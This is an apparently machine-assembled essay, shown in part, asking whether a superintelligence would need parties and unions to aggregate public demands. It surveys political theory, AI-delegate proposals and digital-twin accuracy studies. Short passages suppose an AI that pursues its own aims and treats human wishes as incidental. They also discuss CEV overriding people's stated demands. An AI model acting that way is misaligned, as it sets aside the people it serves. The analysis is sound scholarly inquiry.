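# Would a superintelligence need human organizations to aggregate public demands?

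## What intermediary organizations do

An intermediary organization is a human organization, such as a political party, trade union, interest group or civic association, that carries individuals' demands to a decision-maker. Political scientists have explained these organizations partly by the fact that a government cannot easily find out what millions of people want, and most of those people have little time or occasion to tell it. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis on AI agents that stand in for voters, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) describes modern democracies as reliant on intermediaries that "collect, interpret, and aggregate preferences".

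A superintelligence might remove that difficulty. It would be an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including predicting people. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) uses a similar definition and assumes, rather than argues, that such a system will arrive. Such a system could perhaps work out each person's views itself, without parties or unions as go-betweens. But parties and unions may do more than carry information, so this section starts with the work they actually do.

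### Demands, articulation and aggregation

A public demand is something people ask of those who govern, as distinct from a private wish that nobody has put forward. A commuter who would like a later last train has a wish, and she makes a demand when she signs a petition for one. *The Politics of Taxation in Sweden 1945-1970* (Elvander, 1972) reports that the political scientist David Easton described this step as the conversion of "wants" into "demands". Easton assigned the conversion to "gate-keepers", including parties and interest groups. The encyclopedia article *Interest Groups* cites a slightly different test from Joseph LaPalombara, who defined an interest as a "conscious desire" to have public policy move in some direction. A conscious desire can still be unspoken. An AI that predicts people might detect many unspoken desires, but it is not obvious that it would then have received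 any demands.

Two further terms, interest articulation and interest aggregation, come from Gabriel Almond. *The Politics of the Developing Areas* (Almond and Coleman, 1960) takes a functional approach, comparing political systems by the jobs that each has to get done and by who does them. Interest articulation is the job of putting a demand into words and presenting it to a decision-maker. Interest aggregation is the job of combining many demands into a small number of positions or one decision. *Glossary of key terms* (Newton and van Deth, 2005) describes the product of aggregation as a set of simpler "packages" of opinion.

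*Interest Aggregation and Articulation* (Janda 2011) uses a dispute over steel to illustrate the difference between articulating interests and aggregating them. An industry group backs a subsidy for domestic steel production, and an environmental group lobbies against it because more steel could mean more greenhouse gas. Both groups are articulating interests, which the legislature aggregates when it chooses between them or finds a compromise. A party often does some of this aggregation earlier, because it wants votes from people who disagree and has to offer them all a single programme.

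In Almond's scheme, interest groups mostly articulate and parties mostly aggregate. He and Coleman admitted that the line was "a fluid one", and Janda gives exceptions. A national labour federation has to settle conflicts among its members before it can speak for workers in general, while a green or religious party may press one concern much as a lobby does. Elvander tried to apply the scheme to Swedish tax policy but dropped the terms because he could not say at what point an organization stops articulating and starts aggregating. He instead used a scale running from the interests of one group, through combinations of group interests, to claims about the economy as a whole. The Swedish Farmers' Party moved along that scale. In the 1940s and 1950s it spoke narrowly for the agrarian population, but from about 1960 it took up the concerns of many groups and won a larger and more mixed electorate.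 Articulation and aggregation are therefore better understood as activities than as types of organization.

Elvander also found that stating demands had limited effect. Almost all the organizations he studied submitted written comments on government commissions' tax proposals, but where their wishes differed from the government's, most got their way only on details. This evidence covers one country and one field of policy, but it suggests that a decision-maker who has heard a demand may not act on it.

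### Why ignorance creates intermediaries

The economist Anthony Downs gave the fullest account of how a lack of information creates a role for intermediaries. *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) models parties as teams that seek office only for its income, prestige and power, and that choose policies to win votes. Downs begins with a world in which everyone knows everything. Citizens know which party would benefit them most, so nobody can persuade them to support another. The government knows what each citizen wants and gives everyone's preferences equal weight, because each citizen has one vote.

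He then assumes that parties no longer know exactly what citizens want, that citizens no longer know what the government has done or ought to do for them, and that finding out takes both sides time and money. The government now has to send agents into the electorate to learn what people want and to persuade them that it deserves another term. It keeps giving these agents some of its power until the votes it gains from fitting policy more closely to popular wishes equal the votes it loses from poorer coordination. Some people come to specialize in "discovering, transmitting, and analyzing popular opinion". In the model, their power rises as communication gets worse, which implies that it should fall as communication gets better.

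Because the government needs intermediaries, some persuaders present themselves as representatives of the public while promoting policies that benefit themselves. Downs argues that a rational government discounts their claims but cannot ignore them, since they may have won over many silent voters, and since how much noise they make is some evidence of how strongly they feel.

Party ideologies also help citizens who know little about policy. One vote almost never decides a national election, so most people gain too little from studying policy to justify the effort. Downs defines a party's ideology as its verbal picture of the good society and of the main policies for reaching it. Voters can use it to judge a sample of the party's programme instead of the whole. This works only if parties act roughly as their ideologies suggest, which they have reason to do because they need to keep voters'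 trust.

When discussing AI, it is easy to confuse the government's ignorance of its citizens with the citizens' ignorance of their government. A machine that could predict every citizen's views would cure the first, but citizens still wouldn't know what the government was doing in their name unless the machine also told them and they had reason to believe it.

### Six functions

Almond's two terms are too broad to identify which parts of intermediary organizations' work an AI could replace, so this section divides that work into six functions. Most organizations perform several at once.

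Intermediary organizations compress information by turning a large body of opinion or policy into something short enough to act on. Researchers extracted 67 separate policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, but the candidates offered them to voters as two bundles. Gudiño-Rosero, who uses these data, notes that bundling reduces mental effort for citizens but doesn't guarantee that the bundles suit everyone. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider championed the doctrine of responsible party government. As Chapman explains in a paper on the democratic value of parties, this doctrine justifies parties on the grounds that they simplify the alternatives so that an election can produce a meaningful majority.

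Organizations also bring together people with similar demands. For example, tenants in forty buildings who have each complained separately about the heating might form an association and find that they share the same complaint. LibreTexts' *Influence and Inequality* defines interest groups as associations that pool resources to influence government, and people can hardly pool resources before they have found one another.

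Intermediary organizations filter and rank demands because not all of them can go forward. A union's bargaining committee might receive two hundred proposals from members, take pay and safety to the employer, and leave parking for another year. According to Elvander, Easton thought this reduction essential because a political system that received every demand at once would break down.

Almond's scheme leaves little room for organizations to help people form demands. Elvander objects that Almond writes as if organizations passively recorded what society already wanted, when they may anticipate wants, arouse them and create opinion. Sweden's large wage-earner organizations, for example, helped instigate the separate taxation of husbands and wives that parliament adopted in 1970. Downs's model cannot show this process because it assumes fixed political tastes, although he concedes in a footnote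 that the alternatives on offer influence the preferences of rising generations.

Scholars tend to put holding decision-makers to account first among the functions of parties. A voter who dislikes a budget made jointly by several hundred legislators and a president can vote against the party that passed it. In *Why Parties?*, Aldrich points out that no single official can answer for what the House, the Senate and the president do together. He concludes that only the party, as a collective enterprise competing for the whole range of offices, makes such accountability possible. He quotes Schattschneider's claim that democracy is "unthinkable save in terms of parties" and softens it to "unworkable". But party politicians also have their own priorities, which Steger observes may differ from those of the citizens who depend on them.

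The last function is organizing leverage, meaning the ability to make a decision-maker worse off by withholding cooperation. A bus company can replace one driver who stays at home, but its buses stop if the drivers' union calls a strike.

Predicting what people want could most directly substitute for compressing, clustering and filtering, which all get information from many people to a few. Accountability and leverage instead change what a decision-maker has reason to do, which matters because a ruler may know precisely what the public wants and still have no reason to provide it.

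### Needing organizations and owing them something

An agent needs something instrumentally if it would achieve its aims less well without that thing and has no equally good substitute. Aldrich explains American parties in this way. Politicians want long careers, policy results and power, and they turn to a party only for problems "that cannot be solved as effectively, if at all, through other means".

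On Aldrich's account, a need that parties serve can lapse when technology supplies a substitute, and one such need partly has. In the nineteenth century, he writes, parties were the only feasible means of organizing mass elections, whereas a member of Congress can now build a personal campaign organization that lasts from one election to the next. Parties survived, but in his description they went from controlling their candidates to serving them, and officeholders still had to assemble majorities to govern. This precedent suggests considering separately each function that a superintelligence might take over, since it may be able to replace parties in some functions but not others.

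Whether an AI needs an organization is separate from whether it has a duty to respect that organization. In Downs's model, the governing party trades policy favours for campaign money because it needs television time, but it would be odd to say that it owes the donors those favours. A government may also have no use for a small religious association and still be wrong to dissolve it. Newton and van Deth define civil society as the arena outside the state and the family in which individuals can associate "freely and independently of state regulation", and a right to associate would be worth little if it lasted only as long as the state found the associations useful. So if a superintelligence did not need unions to learn what workers want, that alone would not show that it may ignore or abolish them.

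### Three possible aims

Whether a superintelligence would need human organizations to aggregate public demands may depend on what it is trying to do. Downs argues that every agent in an economy has a private motive and a social function, and that the two can differ. A miner digs coal to earn a wage, and heating other people's houses is a by-product. The parties in his model likewise serve the public because they want office. If the same government had a different motive, it might have no use for the people who now inform it about voters.

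Suppose first that the AI aims to serve the public. It has to know what people want and combine their demands in an acceptable way, so whether it needs organizations to inform it depends largely on how well it can predict. Even if its predictions were excellent, it might need organizations because people may have to meet and argue before they know what they want, and may not accept a result they had no part in reaching. Organizations seem unnecessary as a source of leverage, since nobody has to force such an AI to take the public's side. But the public may be unable to tell whether the AI has that aim, and people who are unsure would have good reason to stay organized even if the AI didn't need them to.

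By contrast, public demands matter to an AI that serves a ruler or a company only so far as ignoring them would lose its principal something, such as votes, customers or public order. The AI would benefit from early and accurate news of discontent, but it might get this better through direct prediction than from any political party. It would have little reason to support a body that can remove the ruler or stop the company's production. An independent union may even harm the principal's interests, and the people subject to the principal may need the union more for that reason.

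The remaining possibility is an AI that pursues its own aims and treats human wishes as incidental at most. It would need human organizations only where human cooperation helped it or human resistance got in its way. How often that would happen depends on how much work people still do. Bostrom and colleagues picture cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, except where buyers specifically want something made by a person. A general strike would threaten very little in that economy. An AI that still relied on people to run its power stations and build its chips would have to take a strike seriously, and might have a use for someone with the authority to call it off.

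## The argument that direct modelling makes organizations unnecessary

If intermediaries owe their power to poor communication, as Downs argued, then an AI that understood every citizen might leave them powerless. This section extends that idea to the claim that such an AI would make organizations unnecessary. The argument is a reconstruction from weaker claims by several writers, none of whom defends all of it.

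### The argument in five steps

1. Decision-makers use intermediary organizations because they cannot attend to everyone individually.
2. A superintelligence could attend to everyone individually.
3. Its individual models would be at least as accurate as what organizations report.
4. Once it has those models, combining people's demands is a matter of computation.
5. So a superintelligence has no instrumental need for intermediary organizations.

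An individual model represents one person, and an AI uses it to predict that person's views or choices. Papers often call it a digital twin.

The conclusion follows only if decision-makers use organizations solely for the reason given in premise 1. A government that began talking to unions because it couldn't talk to every worker may have since found other uses for them, and may still need them when that reason no longer applies.

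Premise 1 therefore implicitly reduces the six functions of intermediary organizations to one, carrying information from many people to a few. This large assumption is easy to miss because the premise is right that governments can't attend to everyone.

The section on what organizations do besides carry information examines premise 1, and the section on how well AI can model what individuals want examines premises 2 and 3. Premise 3 also assumes that people have demands for a model to be accurate about, and the section on whether demands exist before people organize examines that assumption. The section on combining demands when everyone's preferences are known examines premise 4. Even if all four premises were true, people could still ask whether the AI had any right to act on its models and how anyone else could check them. The sections on legitimate representation and on verification cover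 those questions.

### Ballots as lossy bottlenecks

The security technologist Bruce Schneier comes close to premises 1 and 2 in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), using an idea he shares with the AI researcher Tantum Collins. A communication channel is lossy if it loses some of the information that passes through it. Schneier's example is a restaurant menu. A diner has detailed tastes and a good cook could make any number of dishes, but they have no time for a long conversation, so the diner picks from a few dozen options. Similarly, a voter has detailed views and cares about some issues more than others, but on a ballot she can only choose among a handful of candidates or parties. Schneier suggests that she could instead describe her views in detail to an AI system that would press for specific policies on her behalf.

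Most of his other examples concern things that people consume separately, such as clothes, software and music. Streaming services now do much of what radio stations used to do, and they can play a different song to every listener. But a town can't run a different bus timetable for every passenger. Knowing exactly what each passenger wants would help the town choose a good timetable, but some passengers would still get one they didn't want. A reader who commented on Schneier's essay made the related point that restaurants keep menus short partly because a kitchen can only prepare so many dishes. Parties may likewise offer short programmes partly because a government can only do so much in one term.

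Schneier challenges the ballot. He does not discuss unions or interest groups, or claim that AI would make political organizations unnecessary. He calls human deliberation "crucial", sees no clear route from today's representative democracies to the system he imagines, and describes the idea as "still science fiction".

### Winning an election with the less popular position on every issue

The Ostrogorski paradox shows, with a small example, how much information a ballot can lose. The political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt published it in 1976 and named it after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of party machines who wanted to replace permanent parties with temporary single-issue associations.

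Suppose parties X and Y disagree about trams, rents and schools, and each of five voters supports the party she agrees with on more issues.

| | Trams | Rents | Schools | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Result | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 | Y wins 3–2 | X wins 3–2 |

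Voters 1, 2 and 3 each side with X on two of the three issues, so X wins the election. But only voters 1 and 2 agree with X on trams, while the other three agree with Y. Opinion on rents and on schools also splits three to two in favour of Y. If X took its victory as a mandate for its tram policy, it would be mistaken, and nobody could discover the mistake from the ballots. An AI with accurate models of all five voters could count fifteen opinions instead of five votes, and nine of the fifteen favour Y.

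So far this supports the argument for direct modelling, but it isn't obvious that the AI should give these voters what Y proposes. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer, 2025) uses the same pattern of opinions to make the opposite point. Suppose the AI adopts the majority view on each issue, which gives Y's whole programme, and someone then calls a vote between that programme and X's. Voters 1, 2 and 3 each agree with Y's programme on one issue and with X's on two, so they reject Y's programme by 3 votes to 2, even though every item in it had majority support.

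This reversal depends on fairly close divisions. Under Wagner's rule, which Baharav and colleagues extend, the majority programme can't lose to its exact opposite if majorities average at least three quarters across the issues. In the example, the majorities average only 60%. The result also depends on how much each issue matters to each voter. If voter 1 cared more about schools than about trams and rents together, she would vote for Y, and Y would win the election as well as every issue. A good individual model would include how much she cares about each issue, which a ballot can't record.

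The AI would therefore know more than it could learn from any election, but it would still have to decide whether to follow majorities on individual issues or majorities on whole programmes. Someone has to choose what to calculate before this becomes the calculation that premise 4 implies. The calculation itself can also be difficult. Baharav and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether any programme could survive a vote against every alternative. No known method for problems of that kind stays fast in all cases as the number of issues grows.

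### A political agent for every citizen

Several writers would replace the ballot with AI delegates. An AI delegate is an AI agent that one person authorizes to speak, bargain or vote for her. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed the idea, now known as augmented democracy, in a 2018 TED talk. He called the elected representative a bottleneck and a weak spot, since anyone who captures the representative captures the power of everyone she represents. But he thought it naive to ask citizens to vote on every bill themselves. In one two-year Congress, the US House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. In his view, people are short of "cognitive bandwidth", and giving them more to read would make the shortage worse.

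In Hidalgo's scheme, each citizen trains a software agent on data such as her reading habits, social media and psychological tests. She picks the algorithm from an open market, checks how the agent is voting, and either lets it vote on its own or has it ask her before each decision. Each citizen could then have her own software senator. Eventually an algorithm might also draft laws that would win a chosen level of approval.

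Hidalgo worries that a citizen can't read thousands of bills. This differs slightly from the bottleneck in premise 1, which is that a government can't listen to millions of citizens. His plan is also modest. He wants to start with non-binding votes in places such as libraries and graduate schools and see whether people come to trust the system.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders come closer to the wording of premise 1 in *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (AI Frontiers, 2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*. They write that representative democracy exists "because we can't all be in the room for every decision". They imagine an AI proxy that knows a person's political preferences at least as well as she does. It would vote without consulting her when her past behaviour made her position clear, and ask her otherwise. Ballots could then carry hundreds of questions, with more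 choices than yes and no. In their most radical version, millions of proxies debate and vote in a single legislature.

Schneier and Sanders say that for this to work, voters would have to trust their proxies, which might misread voters' views, favour the company that built the proxies or be hacked. They also doubt that people already have political preferences for an AI to find. People develop these preferences through education and argument, so citizens who left the arguing to their proxies might lose the ability to argue and, in time, their convictions. Schneier and Sanders say people may end up letting AI help them deliberate and build consensus, "but nothing more".

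Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, describes the simplest form of the proposal, in which every citizen has one agent and a "democratic swarm" of these agents votes on every bill. Lavi compares the agent to a lawyer because it works for the citizen and knows more than she does about technical matters, but she decides how much freedom it has. Lavi assumes that engineers have already dealt with bias, error and hallucination. The system also needs a constitution to protect some values from swings in public opinion. Lavi worries most that somebody with central authority would have to build the system and then step aside, although people who work hard to gain power seldom want to give it up. For that reason, Lavi accepts that the proposal is "speculative", or even "paradoxical".

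All these delegates take instructions from the people they represent, but the superintelligence in premise 3 need not take any from the people it models, who might not even know that models of them exist. So Lavi and Hidalgo could be right about delegates without supporting the case for an AI that does the modelling itself. They are also trying to improve on legislators, and neither argues that tenants would no longer need a tenants' association.

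The political economist Andrew Hall uses the word superintelligence more modestly. In Free Systems' *Building Political Superintelligence*, he applies "political superintelligence" to tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see facts and trade-offs more clearly, and he rules out a system that "magically solves politics for us". One of these tools would be a tireless delegate that watches representatives on citizens' behalf. Citizens have little time to do this themselves, which leaves representatives free to follow their own ideology or make deals with special interests.

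Hall's experiments give him reasons for caution. He could flip an AI's advice on shareholder votes by slightly rewording the proposal. When he asked agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing. Better agents would presumably waste less time. But agents that have to negotiate amendments and form coalitions are doing what parties now do in a legislature, so giving everyone a delegate may shift the work of aggregation to the delegates without eliminating it.

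Free Systems also makes a claim that counts against the strong conclusion. Hall thinks AI companies will give up meaningful power only if governments, competitors or the public give them reason to. He writes that public demand works only when people organize around it and do more than express concern in polls. On this view, an AI company could know exactly how worried its users were and still be free to ignore them.

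### One AI that hears everyone

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described something more like a single AI that finds out what everybody wants. Confino (2024), in *Sam Altman has an idea to get AI to ‘love humanity’*, reports his thought experiment in which an AI talks to each person for a couple of hours about their values and then accepts that it can't make everybody happy all the time. Two hours with each of eight billion people comes to 16 billion hours, which would keep about eight million officials busy for a year. No government could staff that, but an AI running in enough copies could hold all the conversations at once, which is much of the appeal of premise 2.

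Altman returned to the idea at TED in 2025, saying that "small elite summits" had historically decided a great deal, whereas an AI could talk to everybody on earth and learn their "collective value preference" (transcript in The Singju Post, *OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI, Safety and Power*, 2025). He was discussing who should set limits on AI and said nothing about replacing parties or unions. His example was OpenAI's decision to loosen the restrictions on its image generator after it concluded that users wanted more freedom. OpenAI did what its users wanted, but it also decided whose wishes to consider and what to do about them.

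*LLMs may enable direct democracy at scale*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, goes further towards premise 4. Citizens would write down what they care about in their own words, and language models would merge their statements into one "Collective Views" document. The post estimates that merging a hundred people's views might once have taken five hours of human work, while models running in parallel could merge millions within an hour. Legislators could draft laws from the document, and lobbyists would lose influence.

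One commenter replied that the method of aggregation could be slightly wrong in many ways, some of which could lead to catastrophic mistakes. This objection seems right. If a thousand people want a road and a thousand others want a park on the same land, the summary has to mention one side first and give each side some amount of space, and a hurried reader may act on whichever comes first. Another commenter thought a legislature of randomly chosen citizens would represent the public far more simply. It would also do without candidates and parties, and it wouldn't need a superintelligence.

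### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the oldest and most ambitious of these proposals, Yudkowsky (2004) asks what a superintelligence should do if its programmers could get it to do what they intended. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

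Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everybody. The AI would model people's minds and work out what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agreed. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who held them, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky would also require more agreement before the AI steered people towards a particular future than before it prevented one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop or call a programmer. By the time he finished the paper, he doubted whether some of these rules belonged in the starting design.

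An AI that could do this would not need a party to tell it what people want. It would also try to predict how people would change through contact with one another, which Yudkowsky considers no harder than predicting them individually. The AI might work out what a union's members would decide at a meeting instead of waiting for them to hold one.

But CEV differs from the argument for direct modelling because it works from what people would want under better conditions rather than from the demands they make. Commuters might demand a new motorway that they would not want if they could foresee the traffic it would attract. CEV would tend to follow the better-informed wish, and the commuters might reasonably complain that nobody had listened to them. Yudkowsky sees the danger when humans do this to one another, and he would not believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's volition while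 Fred protested. But he thinks an AI might be entitled to go further because it could extrapolate more reliably.

He also presents CEV as a starting point that would help humanity choose what should come next. People's extrapolated wishes might replace it with a constitution or a "legislative procedure", and the proposal doesn't rule out including parties in that procedure. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account, recommends CEV only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can get an AI to pursue complicated goals as intended.

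### How organizations distort demands

Premise 3 requires only that the AI do at least as well as organizations, so its models need not be perfect, and there are good reasons to think that organizations report people's demands rather badly.

Some people who share an interest never organize. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a tariff on sugar brings five producers $20 million each and costs 50 million households three dollars each. The producers gain $100 million in total, and the households lose $150 million. But each producer has enough at stake to pay for a lobbyist, while a household that joined a campaign against the tariff would spend more than three dollars' worth of time on it. If other people won the campaign, the household would get cheaper sugar anyway. So the producers organize and the households probably don't.

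Olson concluded that large groups organize mainly when they can compel people to join or offer members something outsiders don't get, such as insurance. His examples of groups that suffer in silence included consumers, taxpayers and migrant farm workers. His theory doesn't easily explain large environmental organizations, whose members often get little for their subscriptions that they couldn't get for free. Still, a government that listened only to organizations would hear far too much from groups such as sugar producers. An AI with a model of every household could count three-dollar losses whether or not anyone had complained.

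Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that once people organize, a few leaders come to control the organization. He summed this up as "Who says organization, says oligarchy." He concentrated on socialist parties, especially the German Social Democrats, because they were committed to democracy. If a few leaders came to control even these parties, he reasoned, it would probably happen anywhere. A large membership can't run an organization from day to day, so it hands the work to full-time officials. The officials become experts, gain control of the party's newspapers and money, and come to depend on their posts for a living. Most members are content to let them run the party. In time the leaders grow cautious, since a bold policy might endanger the organization that employs them.

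If he was right, what a union's leaders say the members want is partly what the leaders themselves want. *Union Democracy* (1956), by Lipset, Trow and Coleman, describes a rare exception, an American printers' union in which two internal parties regularly competed for office and members voted incumbents out.

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared the outcomes of 1,779 proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002 with opinion surveys and the positions of major interest groups. Taken together, the groups' positions had almost no correlation with what average citizens wanted. Gilens and Page estimated that average citizens had almost no independent influence on policy, while affluent citizens and organized groups had a good deal. Critics have pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on roughly nine in ten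 of the proposals, so average citizens often got what they wanted even if they had little influence.

These findings make premise 3 easier to believe, since an AI would not have to be very accurate to describe the public better than American interest groups did. But they cast some doubt on premise 1. Gilens and Page used surveys to learn what average citizens wanted, and politicians could have read those surveys too. If policy followed the organized groups anyway, those groups were probably giving politicians something besides information about the public, such as campaign money, and better information would not have replaced it.

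## How well AI can model what individuals want

Premise 3 of the argument for direct modelling is that an AI's models of individuals would be at least as accurate as what organizations report. Nobody can test a superintelligence, but researchers have used existing language models to build digital twins of thousands of people and compared the twins' answers with those people's own. The results vary widely, partly because a twin can score well on one measure and badly on another.

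### Building and scoring a digital twin

To build a digital twin of a person, a researcher collects information about them, such as an interview transcript, several hundred survey answers or a record of past choices. She sets some of the answers aside and gives the rest of the information to a language model, usually in the prompt, which is the text the model reads before it responds. She can also fine-tune the model, which means adjusting its internal parameters by training it on many people's answers. The model then predicts how the person answered the missing questions, and she compares its predictions with the answers she set aside.

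The simplest score is the share of answers that match exactly. But many questions use a scale, and researchers often give partial credit for near misses. If a woman answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her digital twin answers 6, the twin has missed by one step out of a possible six and scores 0.83. Poor predictions can get high scores this way. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) found that random answers scored 0.63.

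Researchers therefore also calculate a correlation, which measures whether people who gave higher answers have twins that did too. It is 1 if the answers line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. Peng and colleagues illustrate the difference with two people who rate how little control they feel they have. One answers 2 and the other 4. If both twins answer 3, each is off by one point, and nobody could tell from them which person feels worse. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still off by one point, but the two people are in the right order. An official deciding whom to help first would prefer the twins that answer 3 and 5, while one who only wanted the average would do better with the twins that both answer 3, since 3 is the true average.

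If most people give the same answer to a question, a twin can score well by giving that answer for everyone. A good test therefore compares the twin with this simple guess and with a twin built only from demographic facts such as age, sex, education and party. People are not perfectly consistent either, so some researchers ask them the same questions again about two weeks later and use how closely their two sets of answers agree as a standard for the twin.

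### Two-hour interviews with a thousand Americans

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test of this kind, which used twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. Participants also completed surveys, experiments and economic games for real money, and two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. The original twins, which used GPT-4o, became known for being about 85% as accurate as people's own second answers. That figure is now out of date because the researchers have repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model. The table gives the new results for 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

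| Source of the prediction | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin built from demographics | 60.4% |
| Twin built from survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin built from the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin built from both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions from demographics were barely more accurate than guessing the most common answer, whereas predictions from the interview and the survey together were more than 13 points more accurate. A much shorter interview would have done nearly as well, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each transcript. An AI may therefore need less than the couple of hours with each person on earth that Altman proposed, at least for questions like these.

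A conventional statistical method that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions matched 72.6% of answers. So a government that had already asked a thousand people a question would not need a language model to predict how everyone else would answer it. A language model can, however, attempt a question nobody has answered yet.

The twins predicted choices less well than opinions. In the economic games, participants decided how much money to share with people or entrust to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins built from interviews and surveys missed by 0.29 on average, slightly more than they would have by predicting the average choice for everyone. Their predictions leaned too far towards whatever would earn the most money. This is worrying because public demands usually involve some sacrifice, such as higher taxes for better trains. An AI might correctly predict that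 a man will tell a pollster he wants better trains and still misjudge how much tax he would pay for them.

Park and colleagues also recruited too few people without a high-school degree, who made up 2.3% of the sample against a target of 10.6%. Several of the researchers have founded or own shares in companies that develop simulations of people, but they designed the study and collected the data before founding those companies.

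### New questions for the same people

Peng and colleagues got a much less favourable result. They used *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who had each answered over 500 questions, many about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people to 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy, news and politics, and compared the 1,784 who took part with their twins on 164 outcomes.

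With partial credit for near misses, the twins scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins built from just 14 demographic facts and 0.734 for a model with no information about the person. The correlation improved more, from 0.145 with demographics to 0.197 with everything, but it was still weak, and Peng and colleagues found lower correlations on political questions. The twins were also not much use for estimating totals, because on a typical question their average was about as far from the true average as the average answer of ten randomly chosen people would be.

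The questions probably explain much of the gap between the two studies. Park and colleagues hid each target question from the twin and removed questions that closely resembled the interview, but the twins built from surveys still had the person's other answers to the same survey. The twins in the later study had to use data such as personality tests to predict views on topics such as hiring algorithms. The choice of model seems to matter less, since the newer models Peng and colleagues tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall than GPT-4.1. So an AI that had people's answers to many political questions could probably predict fairly well whether they want higher pensions. It would be less reliable about the new proposals a decision-maker would want to ask about, such as a bypass the council proposed this morning.

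More information about a person improves an AI's predictions, up to a point. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built AI twins of 500 people from a German household panel, using up to 766 answers from each person. Their best accuracy was 78.8% and their best correlation was 0.59, and most of the improvement came before they added the last quarter of the data. But only about seven of their 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while many of the others were about work, housing, income or migration. Accuracy on those other questions doesn't show that an AI can infer what people want. For example, an AI might correctly infer that a woman rents her flat but not whether she wants rent control.

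### The typical answer and the person's answer

AI models may predict individuals poorly because they tend to give the average answer for people with the same profile. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used two models to build twins of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, based on facts such as their country and personal values. For 15 questions about attitudes, they also estimated the average answer among people with the same profile. The twins' answers correlated with that average at 0.59 for one model and 0.55 for the other, but correlated with the actual people's answers at only 0.28 and 0.26.

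Suppose three quarters of the older farmers in a district oppose a wind farm and the rest support it. A model that gives the typical answer would predict that they all oppose it. It would be right about most of the farmers but would count no supporters. Running the model again wouldn't fix this. Suchecki and Florès found that repeated runs added only 12% as much variation as real people show around the typical answer for their profile.

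The twins' opinions were also too closely correlated. By the researchers' measure, people's answers to the 15 questions varied along nearly ten independent dimensions, but the twins' answers varied along only about five. This should concern anyone whose reason for replacing the ballot is that it reduces many opinions to a few options. A set of twins with only the usual combinations of opinions would also lose some of that variety, and the loss would be harder to notice because every citizen would appear to have her own model.

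These were small, cheap models, and better data reduces the problem. Park and colleagues calculated that a single dimension accounted for 14% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 43% for twins built from demographics and 24% for twins built from interviews and surveys. Unlike the demographic twins, the interview and survey twins also agreed more often with the person they modeled than with a simulation of nobody in particular.

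An AI can also appear to understand a population when it has mostly learned the population's reputation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) tested two small models on 42 questions in 30 countries. When the prompt gave only age, birth year and gender, one model's national averages had essentially no correlation with the real ones. Naming the country raised the median correlation to 0.52, but predictions of individuals remained close to useless in every version of the test. Averaging neighbouring countries' survey results, without any AI, came closer to the true national figures.

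*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into AI, proposes a standard test of how accurately digital twins built on language models represent the views of demographic segments. The test is a useful check on a model's stereotypes, but a good result would show only that the model knows what, say, older rural voters tend to think. Premise 3 requires it to tell one older rural voter from another. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), a study of personality questionnaires, likewise concludes that a low average error is not in itself evidence that a model has modeled an individual accurately.

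### Predicting political choices

None of the studies above compares an AI with organizations, as Premise 3 does. The nearest test is a 2024 study in Brazil by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, which is the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis. In an online experiment during the 2022 election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the Lula and Bolsonaro programmes. The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from their age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

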